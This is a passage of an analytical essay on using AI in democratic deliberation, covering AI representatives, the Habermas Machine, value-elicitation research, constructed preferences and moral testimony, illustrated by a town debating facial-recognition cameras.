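Even an attentive user may be unsure what to compare her agent with. Jarrett and colleagues use the outcome the group would have reached if she had taken part, but taking part can change people's minds. In Anthis and colleagues' study, participants' preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points over a direct discussion. Some of this movement may be because people answer the same question inconsistently, but some was probably a response to arguments.

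Suppose, then, that the driver would have come to support limited use after hearing about the bias test at the meeting. An agent that backed limited use for her would meet Jarrett and colleagues' standard, but when she read about it at home, she would think it had misrepresented her. If she then changed the position it gave for her back to a ban, the agent would match her current view but move further from that standard. Habermolt can't distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it is, which would help if users can tell.

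### The comparison with elected representatives

Defenders of AI representatives can reply that elected representatives face the same problem. Few residents could say how their councillor voted on last month's agenda, let alone how she should have voted on each item. She has one vote for thousands of people who disagree with each other, and they may have to wait years to replace her. An AI representative acts for one person, records its positions in writing and can be corrected the same day. It seems unfair to reject AI representatives for being imperfect when democracies accept imperfect councillors.

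Elected councillors also represent people imperfectly, which is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect fidelity from an AI agent. The reply is also persuasive for decisions that a resident would otherwise ignore, where even a rough statement of her concerns may be better than none. But voters have help supervising a councillor. Her votes are public, and rivals and journalists have reasons to look for bad ones, so one attentive person can warn thousands. Only the resident knows enough about her own views to check her AI agent, so if she doesn't, probably nobody will.

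Councillors also make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. Agents built on the same few models can all err in the same direction, as Gemini did when it recommended the AfD too often. A town could reduce this risk by using several models and publishing tests of each, but Habermolt's externally run agents, which presumably used a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar to one another as those of the other agents.

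People who work on such tools seem wary of going much further. At the Seoul workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the statement they rejected most was that by 2036 humans would be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

A resident with no time to consider a decision can also abstain and leave it to those who have thought about it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments by Mooers and colleagues in which letting voters delegate their votes worked less well than either having everyone vote or allowing people to abstain. Those experiments tested delegation to other people, so AI representatives might do better, but nobody has yet shown that they work better than abstention.

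## The case for working out values between people

The retired teacher and the bus driver could use nearly all of these systems without meeting. Each would deal with a machine, and the council would receive a statement, a set of values or a vote. Several political theorists think this removes the part of politics in which people discover what they and their neighbours value. Their objections rest on different ideas of what politics is for, and some of the objections are stronger than others.

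### What Habermas meant by agreement

The designers of the Habermas Machine named it for Habermas's idea of agreement, which Palomo Hernández thinks they misread. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". He asks people to be open to agreement while they argue. A shopkeeper who wants the cameras argues in this spirit if he gives the teacher reasons and seriously considers hers. If the shopkeeper only wants to get his way, Habermas calls his conduct strategic. Their discussion can be a good one even if they don't agree on anything.

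On this reading, a system that searches for the statement people will most approve of has the wrong goal. The teacher and the driver would probably both approve of "the police must respect residents' rights", but neither would learn from it why the other is worried.

Palomo Hernández adds that, for Habermas, every decision must remain open to challenge, and so must the choice of topics and the rules of debate. The machine's sessions end with a winning statement, as if the argument were over. Participants also didn't choose their topics. A language model generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One example asked about increasing corporate taxes "further", which can suggest they have already gone up a lot.

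Some of this criticism applies to the experiments more than the machine, and Palomo Hernández accepts that a group could use it on its own questions. He also accuses the designers of only maximising the group's total satisfaction, but that description fits a 2022 predecessor better than the later machine, which compares drafts in pairs. He overstates his case when he writes that the machine has failed if it produces no agreement. In the first of the main experiments, more than 60% of groups were still divided at the end but had a statement.

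The remaining, narrower objection is that the machine picks drafts for their predicted popularity. Designers could instead ask each side to rate how well each draft states that side's reasons, then choose the draft whose lowest rating is highest. This would favor statements that are fair to people who still disagree.

### Learning from someone who disagrees

Other critics are more concerned about the missing conversation than about the goal. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that disagreements, and the emotions they bring, help people understand the values beneath a position. He thinks this friction is the most useful part of the process, whereas the machine's designers count avoiding it as an advantage. If the driver tells the teacher that she is afraid for her sons, the teacher can ask what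 has happened to them, and the driver can tell from the question what the teacher has missed. The two women lose this exchange when the machine writes a paragraph on their behalf.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think the exchange is also worth having for its own sake. A teacher who softens her view because of what the driver told her has responded to another person, which she would not have done by reaching the same view alone. They also suspect that people compromise more readily in person, where they are somewhat accountable to those they can see.

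An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University takes this further, arguing that people form their interests in lasting groups, by bargaining with others they will have to face again, rather than bringing finished interests to a discussion. One of its examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and rural organisers. When the US Supreme Court in 2022 overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the country, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim groups, its Black barbershops and parts of its rural base supported the decision. Leaders from each side met, argued about which goals they still shared and where each could pursue its own, and stayed in the coalition. The following year it helped pass a large package of social legislation.

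This is a good example of people learning to work with values they reject, but a demanding one, since ISAIAH's organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday. The story comes from the coalition's former director, and the essay acknowledges that most such groups are nothing like it and that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to power. The essay also criticises citizens' assemblies because their members meet for a short time and then go home, so the example doesn't favour assemblies over AI.

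Demos, a British think tank, has begun to find out whether any of this works online. Its *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden in which over 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Demos then chose 41 of them at random, to reflect the borough's population, for three online sessions on adult social care. mySociety's *Waves* explains that the project's AI tools are meant to make it cheaper and quicker for people to have their say, find consensus and work through trade-offs.

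Participants began on video and then moved into small groups with sound only. Demos had wondered whether people would speak more freely if nobody could see them, but turning the video off didn't seem to make much difference, and several participants said they would have preferred to see each other. According to Demos, starting on video mattered more, because people could then remember who was speaking when they had only sound. Feedback was very positive, and staff could see participants bonding.

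So relationships can form through a screen, which counts against the strictest version of the view that people must meet in person. But Demos was reporting on its own project and had no comparison group. People who have got on well for an evening may also misstate each other's reasons, and Demos doesn't describe any test of whether participants could explain what another resident cared about or why.

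Sætra rightly complains that the Habermas Machine study did not measure whether participants understood opposing views better or came to respect the people who held them, but he offers no such measurement for friction either. In Li and colleagues' experiment with the reflector, ten minutes of human discussion made members of like-minded groups more extreme, so talking to people doesn't automatically teach anyone about the other side. That requires someone from the other side to be in the group and to speak.

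### Who gets into the room

People often don't speak in discussions, or aren't there. In Camden, small groups ran their own discussions for part of the time, and software nudged people who had been quiet. Groups improved with practice, and 83% to 93% of participants, depending on the session, agreed that they had opportunities to share their views. But some groups were silent at first, and one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word", apparently because they were nervous. Several participants found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. Demos concludes that whether to do without human facilitators is still an open question.

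Facilitators bring their own difficulties, as two critics of AI mediation inadvertently show. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) describe the European Citizens' Panels, the European Union's version of a citizens' assembly. Facilitators and their assistants took notes on what people said, summarised it and sorted it into a database. The organisers then pooled the groups' proposals and wrote the final set that everyone voted on. This is fairly similar to what the Habermas Machine does, except that the participants had talked to each other first.

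In a 2023 panel on studying and training abroad, the organisers used an image generator to create fictional people the policy was meant to help, hoping that participants would empathise with them. Several of these characters were women of colour, but real women of colour were mostly missing from the panels. This clearly illustrates the critics' complaint about AI, although the panel had already failed to include these women before the organisers used the image generator.

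Oleart and Palomo Hernández would put the effort into parties, trade unions and social movements rather than into saving the panels. These groups can bring a conflict into public life and keep it there. This is consistent, and it makes their position harder to dismiss by pointing to the faults of assemblies. But it doesn't help the driver much if she can't get to a union meeting.

Supporters of AI can therefore claim that a private conversation on a phone would reach people whom assemblies miss, but one survey experiment gives a reason to doubt this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberative events to 1,850 people in Germany, chosen to match the adult population by age, gender, region and education. The descriptions covered 12 tasks, such as summarising content, checking facts and translating. Each respondent saw six, with three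 randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about the quality of the process, including whether it was fair and they trusted it.

| Outcome | Average rating | Change when AI did the task | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 3.95 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
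| Expected quality | 4.16 | −0.29 | −0.22 |

The penalty is real but small, as the last column shows by dividing each change by the spread of the ratings. It also varies with people's views on AI. The model implies a drop in willingness of about 0.56, nearly double the average, for someone who rated AI's risks two points higher than most but whose views on AI were otherwise average. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch fear a new divide in who takes part, on top of the existing one between people who are interested in politics and people who aren't.

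Respondents were especially unenthusiastic about AI summarising content and aggregating opinions, the tasks its supporters most want it to do. They minded AI checking facts much less.

The survey compared AI with humans doing the same task, so it didn't test whether people would prefer seven minutes with a chatbot to several weekends in a hall. The time saved might easily outweigh a penalty of this size. Respondents also only read descriptions and didn't deliberate themselves. Experience may change people's minds, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The survey results bear on who would take part, but they don't show whether AI would have left respondents with a better or worse understanding of anyone's values.

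### What a procedure is worth apart from its results

Suppose an AI representative could correctly predict every vote the driver would cast. The council's decisions would be the same whether or not she took part. Lazar and Manuali think something would still be missing, because democracy has value beyond the decisions it produces. They distinguish six values, of which the first three matter in themselves and the others matter because of what they bring about.

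- **Equality:** everyone has an equal say over those who hold power.
- **Authorisation:** officials act with the people's permission and answer to them.
- **Participation:** taking part in public life is itself part of living well.
- **Conciliation:** people with opposed interests find compromises, and those who lose have reason to accept it.
- **Transformation:** people change their political preferences by engaging with one another.
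- **Collective intelligence:** a group makes better choices by drawing on what its members know.

They then judge four uses of language models by these values.

| Use of AI | What it could serve | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising what the public says | Every value except perhaps equality, if the summaries are accurate | All six, if the summaries drop or distort what people said |
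| Combining opinions into new statements | Conciliation, by finding compromises | Conciliation, because losers can't check how the result came about |
| Representing absent people | Some benefits of direct participation, for little effort | Participation, conciliation and transformation, and perhaps collective intelligence |
| Facilitating discussion | Modest help for online groups | Willingness to compromise, if it replaces meetings in person |

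Summaries do best, but only if they are good. Lazar and Manuali cite researchers who used language models to summarise public comments to a US government agency and found subtle but significant changes of meaning. They also worry that a model will report the common points and miss a rare one, such as a warning from a small group that a policy would hurt them. Lazar and Manuali hold AI to a higher standard than a civil servant because a single model can repeat its mistake everywhere. The models in those tests are long out of date, but this reason still holds, and it applies to AI representatives too.

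Lazar and Manuali are sceptical about generated statements partly for the reason Revel and Pénigaud gave: a resident who loses can check a vote count but not a model's verdict. They also don't believe that politics is short of proposals. A statement may win support in an experiment because the participants are there to be reasonable and have little at stake, and almost any method looks good under those conditions.

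The objection to opacity is weaker if residents vote on what the model has written. In the Habermas Machine they do, under a rule that anyone can check, so the only thing hidden from them is why they were given those drafts and not others. That matters because whoever writes the options has some power over the result. A council clerk who drafts a motion has this power too, but residents can question the clerk.

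The argument from participation is harder for defenders of AI to answer, at least when it is about AI representatives, because making them more accurate doesn't give the driver back the experience of taking part. Defenders can say that she has little of that experience now. If she works shifts and has never been to a council meeting, an AI system that summarises the papers and records her objection lets her take part more than she did before. This is a good answer if she makes the objection herself, but it doesn't cover an agent that objects for her while she is at work.

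Lazar and Manuali, like Revel and Pénigaud, want to keep language models out of binding decisions. They would instead use AI in everyday public discussion to translate and simplify documents, help people find information and moderate online arguments. They even see a place there for some of the AI-supported forums they criticise, provided nobody treats the output as settling anything.

### Keeping the losing side's reasons alive

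This leaves open what people should do when they have talked, understood each other and still disagree. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers answers with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values will always conflict, such as liberty with equality, justice with mercy, and security with freedom. Listening can't remove these conflicts, so politics can only maintain what Berlin called "an uneasy equilibrium", which people have to keep repairing.

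Wichers concludes that democracy "institutionalizes losing". Opposition parties, courts and protections for minorities let people who lose a decision keep contesting it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes the same point in terms of self-interest, since a faction will give up power peacefully only if it has some chance of winning it back.

An AI system, by contrast, has to optimise for something, and Wichers thinks that by choosing what, its designers take a side before anyone speaks. The designers are unelected, they make the choice in code, and the people who lose by it have no standing to appeal. She thinks better training can't fix this, because a system that aims at consensus will always smooth over the disagreements that politics exists to handle.

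Wichers accepts some uses of AI. She approves of Japan's Team Mirai, whose chatbot took more than 38,000 questions and over 6,000 suggestions from voters before this year's lower house election. The party learned from the chatbot that a significant minority doubted the popular promise to cut the consumption tax. It chose to represent them and won 11 seats. She also accepts the Taiwanese consultation process vTaiwan, whose software, Polis, lets participants vote on each other's statements. Polis highlights statements that win support across opposing groups, which makes divisive views less visible. Wichers notices this bias but tolerates it because politicians still make the decision.

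The same defence would cover the Habermas Machine if a council read its statement and then debated and voted as usual. Her objection is therefore to one way of using such systems, although she presents it as categorical. The extra weight that minorities had in the machine's revised statements is also some evidence against her prediction that such systems will underweight dissent, although those statements may still have left out the minorities' reasons. Voting rules and agendas also involve many choices made in advance. A council could treat the system's objective like any other rule, by setting it in public and letting residents argue for a different one.

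But Berlin's point about loss is important for anyone who wants residents to understand their decisions. If the town allows limited use of the cameras, the teacher loses the freedom to cross the square without being checked by the police, and no bias test will restore it. If the town announced that it had "balanced" safety and privacy, it would conceal this loss. A resident who understood the decision could say what the teacher had lost, even if he thought the loss was justified.

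### Whose words

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, raises a further worry about the language of these statements, drawing on Habermas and the philosopher Charles Taylor, whose definition of values Klingefjord and colleagues used for their interviews. Taylor thinks that people judge their own desires with words such as "noble" or "vile", which they share with a community and keep revising together. Habermas adds that the terms in which someone describes her needs must be open to criticism from others. A chatbot supplies such words fluently, but it has no needs of its own to reconsider and can't be persuaded as a neighbour can. Its developers may also have ruled some words out. Monti fears that if models supply the terms in which a whole public discusses its values, whoever controls the models will gain a kind of domination over everybody else.

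There are already small examples. GPT-4 put "loyalty and blessing" on the values card of a woman who had said neither word. The party Team Mirai published the code for its chatbot, which included a list of blocked terms that limited the chatbot's replies on some issues. The chatbot also ran on Claude, which had limits set by its developer, Anthropic. Wichers reports that it is unclear whether the party knew about the specific word restrictions.

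Monti makes a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether people absorb a model's vocabulary or ignore it. People have always borrowed their moral language from churches, newspapers and parties, and Taylor himself says that speakers constantly reshape the language they inherit. Borrowed words can also free people to express themselves. A resident who has never managed to say what bothers her about the cameras may recognise it at once in a sentence a model offers.

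Monti cites evidence that the values in a model's answers vary erratically with language and context. This makes a single imposed vocabulary less likely, but it also means that a skilled developer can steer those values. The danger seems greatest where the model's version replaces the original. A town could ask residents to write in their own words before they see any draft, and publish those texts beside the summary. The teacher could then read both the driver's "my sons" and the summary's "unequal error rates".

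## Whether people have settled values for AI to find

A town may ask residents to write in their own words before they read an AI system's summary, to protect the views they already hold. But some residents may have no settled view until somebody asks for one, and being asked then helps to form the view they give.

In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) mostly sides with the view that people often form their values as they answer questions about them. He opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them." The third umpire stands for the view Slovic mostly favors. The first two stand for the view that people have values before anyone asks, and they differ only on how accurately people report them.

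An AI interviewer measures residents' existing values if those values are settled before the interview, and its designers should then worry about measurement errors. But if residents form their values during the interview, the questions help shape what the interviewer records.

The view that people have settled values for AI to find has respectable support. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as goals that guide people across many situations. *AI and My Values* explains that such broad values stay fairly stable through a person's life. A retired teacher who cares about privacy will probably still care about it next year, but it is harder to establish how much she cares about it compared with something else.

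### A preference that reverses

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked people to compare bets in two ways that ought to give the same answer. One pair consisted of a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average result of playing a bet many times is its expected value:

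$$EV = p\,w - (1-p)\,l$$

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *w* is the prize and *l* is the loss. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 and the long shot is worth 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94, a difference of one cent.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. They chose the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 73% of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

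On average, students priced safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and long shots $3.56 above it. Someone who applied those margins to the pair above would ask $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot. If those prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, then by choosing the safe bet she is in effect choosing $3.88 over $7.50. A trader could sell her the long shot for $7.50, let her swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back for $3.88. She would end up with neither bet and $3.62 less.

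Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to a difference in how people price bets and choose between them. To set a price, people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. When choosing between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds count for more. Later experiments that Slovic reviews support a related explanation, that people focus more on dollar amounts when they have to answer in dollars. When researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

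Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic also gave 14 students long individual instructions and let them play for real money. Those students still chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted after they tested for thirteen possible flaws. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A resident who answers one survey about cameras faces none of these conditions.

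These experiments concern preferences between bets and are easy to overinterpret. The students presumably wanted both good odds and a large prize throughout, but the weight they gave to each changed. So the experiments count against settled priorities among values more than against settled values, and a council needs to know people's priorities when safety and privacy conflict.

The teacher might favour a ban if she has to choose between policies in the survey. If she has to say how many mistaken stops she would accept for each arrest, she will be thinking about the arrests, and might accept more scanning than she expected. Neither answer has to be her real one. Something similar may have happened when the Home Office asked people about live facial recognition. Just over half of those who said it was "never" acceptable for finding suspects accepted it once the questionnaire mentioned murder.

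### Questions people haven't thought about

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff expressed the general doubt in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997) applied the constructive view to public input on environmental decisions. *Measuring Labile Values* ("labile" means easily changed) warns that when people haven't worked out their values, the way researchers ask about them can do much to shape them. A questioner can make people's answers noisier, push them in one direction or make them too extreme.

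This warning applies to some people more than others. The bus driver has worried for years about the police stopping her sons, and a clumsy question probably won't change that. Her neighbour first heard of the cameras this morning, so an interviewer who asks them both the same questions could be recording her values but helping to form his. There may be many people like him, since only a quarter of those in the Home Office survey had heard even a fair amount about the subject.

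### Objectives people forget to list

Even people who know a decision well leave out much of what they care about when they list it unaided. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them and marked which of these they had already written down.

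| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Already listed | Missed at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are averages per person. The abstract says that people omitted "nearly half" of their objectives, but in all three studies they omitted slightly more than half. The students choosing internships did no better, even though they had a week to think, a reminder to keep thinking and permission to consult others.

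The missing objectives also mattered to the students. In the first study, 71% of students failed to list at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% missed the most important one. The students choosing internships rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

On the thermometer view, the master list reminded people of what they already valued. On the constructive view, some of them valued an objective only after they saw it on the list. Bond and colleagues have some evidence against the constructive view, because they included a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", in the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. The low score shows that the students were paying attention, but it doesn't show that they would have resisted a plausible suggestion, since few people take a summer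 internship to mentor the staff.

An AI interviewer faces the same problem. If it asks only open questions, it will probably miss much of what the resident values, and if it offers suggestions, it may record values the resident never had. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people consider too narrow a range of objectives and don't think deeply enough within that range. People listed more objectives when they were given category names, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Sample objectives helped less. An interviewer could therefore tell the teacher that most people leave out something important, or ask whether anything about fairness matters to her, before it suggests an answer.

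### A month of chat and a questionnaire

An AI system might avoid leading questions by inferring values from ordinary conversation. *AI and My Values*, published in January 2026, tested this with the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), a set of exercises in which people examine what a model has inferred about them. The researchers recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Over about a month, participants sent an average of 159 messages each to Day, a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to chat like a good friend, and they did not mention values.

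Participants also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, which has 57 items covering 19 values. Each item describes what matters to a person, and participants rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. A language model then read each participant's chats and answered the same items on the participant's behalf.

The model matched people's own answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. A better measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which allows for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones:

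$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the share of answers in which the person gave the rating *i* and the model gave *j*, and *E* is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

| Value | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
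| Equality and justice | 57.1% | 0.35 |
| Safety and stability of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The last row shows that a profile can look accurate without telling us anything about the individual. If nearly everybody values their own ideas highly, a model that gives everyone a high score will usually be close. (The percentages fit 21 sets of answers better than they fit 20, a discrepancy the researchers don't explain.) The results are discouraging for the town, since the model did barely better than chance on the safety of society, and privacy isn't among the 19 values.

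Its attempts to speak for people went better. Participants rated unlabelled answers to five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, from 1 (nothing like me) to 6. Participants had written three of the questions themselves. On these three, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, answers based only on their questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, and answers written to express the opposite of their values averaged 2.27. So people could tell a good imitation from its opposite, although the ratings didn't separate an answer's position from its style. Answers based on random values averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some participants gave these answers moderate scores because the answers were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone.

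### Explanations that changed people's minds

Participants could then read the model's reasons for each questionnaire answer. Some spotted bad evidence at once. The model had rated wealth as unimportant to one man, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, and he called the argument "super forced". Others learned something by comparing the model's answers with their own. One woman had given herself 5 out of 6 for caring about nature, while the model gave her 2. She thought the gap was fair, because she cared a lot but did little about it.

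In a third, more worrying case, a man had given himself 5 for wanting his country to be secure and stable. The model gave him 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about the subject. It had treated the subject's absence from his chats as a lack of interest. The fluent explanation led him to doubt his earlier answer and agree with the model: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers call this automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine's output.

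An onlooker would find it hard to tell his change of mind from the woman's, since both revised their view of themselves after reading a well-written account. Her new view was perhaps more reliable because she could check it against what she did about nature, whereas his was based only on what he hadn't happened to say. But his original answer of 5 may not have been reliable either. Another participant found the same item hard to answer because "secure and stable" sounded Republican to her, and several said that changing one word would have changed their answer.

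By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. The researchers note that they studied how accurate people thought the profiles were, and that a persuasive explanation can affect this judgement. They recommend that a system give reasons against its conclusions as well as for them, and link each claim to the messages it relies on. With such links, the man in the third case might have noticed that the model had no messages to link to.

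### When choices and reasons disagree

A profile can also be wrong because people give conflicting evidence of their values. Suppose a resident votes for unrestricted use of the cameras but writes that nobody should have to identify himself to the police without cause. His vote suggests that he puts safety first, but his explanation suggests privacy.

*Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) would generally give a person's explanation of a choice more weight than the choice itself. It starts from the philosophical idea that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that if someone reached a choice by weighing values, those values should show up in the reasons he gives. The system it describes estimates a participant's value priorities from both his choices and his explanations, then picks follow-up questions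 meant to resolve conflicts between the two.

Liscio and colleagues tested the methods on data from a large survey about the energy transition. Taking the conflicts into account improved the estimates of individual priorities. They acknowledge that their strategy for choosing follow-up questions did not do substantially better than similar baselines. So the evidence for taking conflicts into account is stronger than the evidence for their way of choosing questions.

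Putting reasons first makes sense if people deliberated, but not everyone does. The resident may have voted as his friends did and found a respectable reason afterwards. He may also have listed only some of his reasons, as the business students did, and a missing one may have decided his vote. Or his vote and his values may not conflict. If he wrongly believes that the cameras scan only wanted people, he can value privacy and still vote for unrestricted use. An interviewer should therefore ask what he thinks the cameras do before concluding that his values are inconsistent. If he really is torn, the interviewer should record that, because a single ranking would hide it.

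### What a person's approval proves

Designers of AI interviewers often ask people whether a profile is right, and the answers are usually encouraging. In the trial of Moral Graph Elicitation, for example, 89% of participants felt well represented. Suppose the driver approves a profile that says she cares about who suffers when software makes mistakes. She may recognise something she has long believed, or the wording may have persuaded her, or she may be tired or reluctant to contradict a friendly interviewer. Politeness was a particular risk in the VAPT study, because participants came from the researchers' own networks and gave their answers during a video call.

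A simple check is to ask residents to pick out their own profile from a pair. The driver could read hers beside one drawn from the teacher's interview. The model would have to write both in the same style and leave out names and giveaway details such as her sons. Both women want a ban, so the driver would have to recognise her profile by its reasons. This would be much harder than the blind comparisons in the VAPT study, where the rival was often a deliberate opposite and participants found it obvious. If residents picked their own profiles no more often than chance, their earlier approval would be very weak evidence that the profiles captured their reasons.

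Testing whether a profile can persuade people that they hold a new value requires a different experiment. Researchers could randomly select half of the residents and add to their profiles one plausible value that never came up in their interviews, with an equally fluent explanation. Some residents would object, but others might approve, and comparing the results with those for unaltered profiles would show how much good writing increases approval. Researchers would need to tell participants about the change afterwards so that the experiment doesn't leave them with the added value.

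A retest after a delay would make this more informative. Bond and colleagues had their executive students rank their objectives a week after listing them, partly to make them less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Residents could likewise say a week later, without seeing the profile, what matters to them about the cameras. If the planted value appears more often among people whose profiles contained it than among those whose profiles did not, the profile has had a lasting effect. This comparison is necessary because people's answers also drift for other reasons, so a change alone would not show that the AI caused it.

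Researchers could also have a model predict the driver's answer to a new case from her profile, provided she answers before reading the prediction. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, used a related method on values that people say they would never trade for anything, such as preserving old-growth forest. Asking participants to think of counterexamples had some effect on how firmly they held those values. An interviewer could ask the same of a resident who says that no number of arrests could justify scanning a crowd.

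However, a profile can predict a person's decisions correctly and still be wrong about their reasons. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches* reviews decades of research in which simple weighted sums predicted the decisions of professionals such as radiologists very well, although the professionals claimed to reason in more complicated ways. So the new cases have to be ones where different reasons lead to different answers. A case in which the police want more cameras wouldn't distinguish the teacher from the driver, because both would say no.

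Politeness is the easiest problem to fix. Someone other than the interviewer can collect judgments of the profile anonymously and ask what is wrong with it instead of whether it is right.

### Accuracy and fair influence

These tests suit the thermometer view best, because they depend on the driver already having priorities to recognise. Her neighbour had no settled priorities before his interview, so he can't recognise a profile of them. He may sincerely approve of the priorities he and the interviewer arrived at together, but his approval doesn't show that the interviewer discovered anything. It doesn't show that the interviewer did anything wrong either, since people also form their views by talking to friends.

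For the driver, an interviewer has to be accurate. Its designers should publish how often it gets people wrong and on which values, and make its mistakes easy to correct. For her neighbour, they need to show that the process was fair. One way to test this is to interview similar residents with different models, different opening questions and the options in a different order. If people who hear about arrests first consistently rank safety highest, the order of the questions has influenced the town's decision. A designer concerned only with accuracy might treat the difference as noise and average it out, and the residents would never learn about it.

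A fair process also gives people more than one way to express what they care about. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that direct, neutrally worded questions are poorly suited to drawing out some environmental values, especially ethical ones, and examines indirect methods that use stories and emotion. The driver's story about her sons might tell an interviewer more than her ranking of three policies. There is also a precedent for helping the public work through its values openly, so that people can see the process is doing more than reading values they already hold. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel) describes two forums on long-term energy policy in West Germany that combined focus groups with formal questions about how much weight participants gave to different values.

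An interviewer can help the town tell which residents are like the driver and which are like her neighbour by asking about the same conflict in several ways, for example as a choice between policies, as a number of acceptable mistakes and as a story about one person in the square. The council has some reason to treat a resident's answers as settled if they agree. If they don't, the interviewer should report the disagreement instead of picking one answer. If 300 of the town's 1,000 residents put safety first in one format and privacy first in another, the council should know that before it counts them on either side.

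## Whether a good decision requires people to understand its reasons

Even when the council knows which residents have settled priorities, it still has to weigh safety against privacy. Suppose an AI adviser could do this and was reliably right. *AI as IA* (2025) describes Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal for such a moral adviser, which would know more and process information better than any trusted human expert. Nobody has shown that such a system exists, and it would be hard to show because a town can check moral advice only against other moral judgements. Still, assuming that the adviser is right removes the most obvious objection to following it, that it might be wrong, and leaves the question of what people would still lose by following it.

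In the town, the adviser recommends that the police use live facial recognition only with a judge's warrant for each deployment. It gives no reasons. The council adopts the rule and the residents obey it.

### Taking a moral answer on trust

Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which one person relies on another. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) quotes an example from Alison Hills in which Eleanor, who enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure" moral testimony. Many people find it odd to rely on such testimony, but they wouldn't find it odd if Eleanor asked her friend whether animals can suffer.

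Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) argues that if there are moral facts, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, so deferring to them should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

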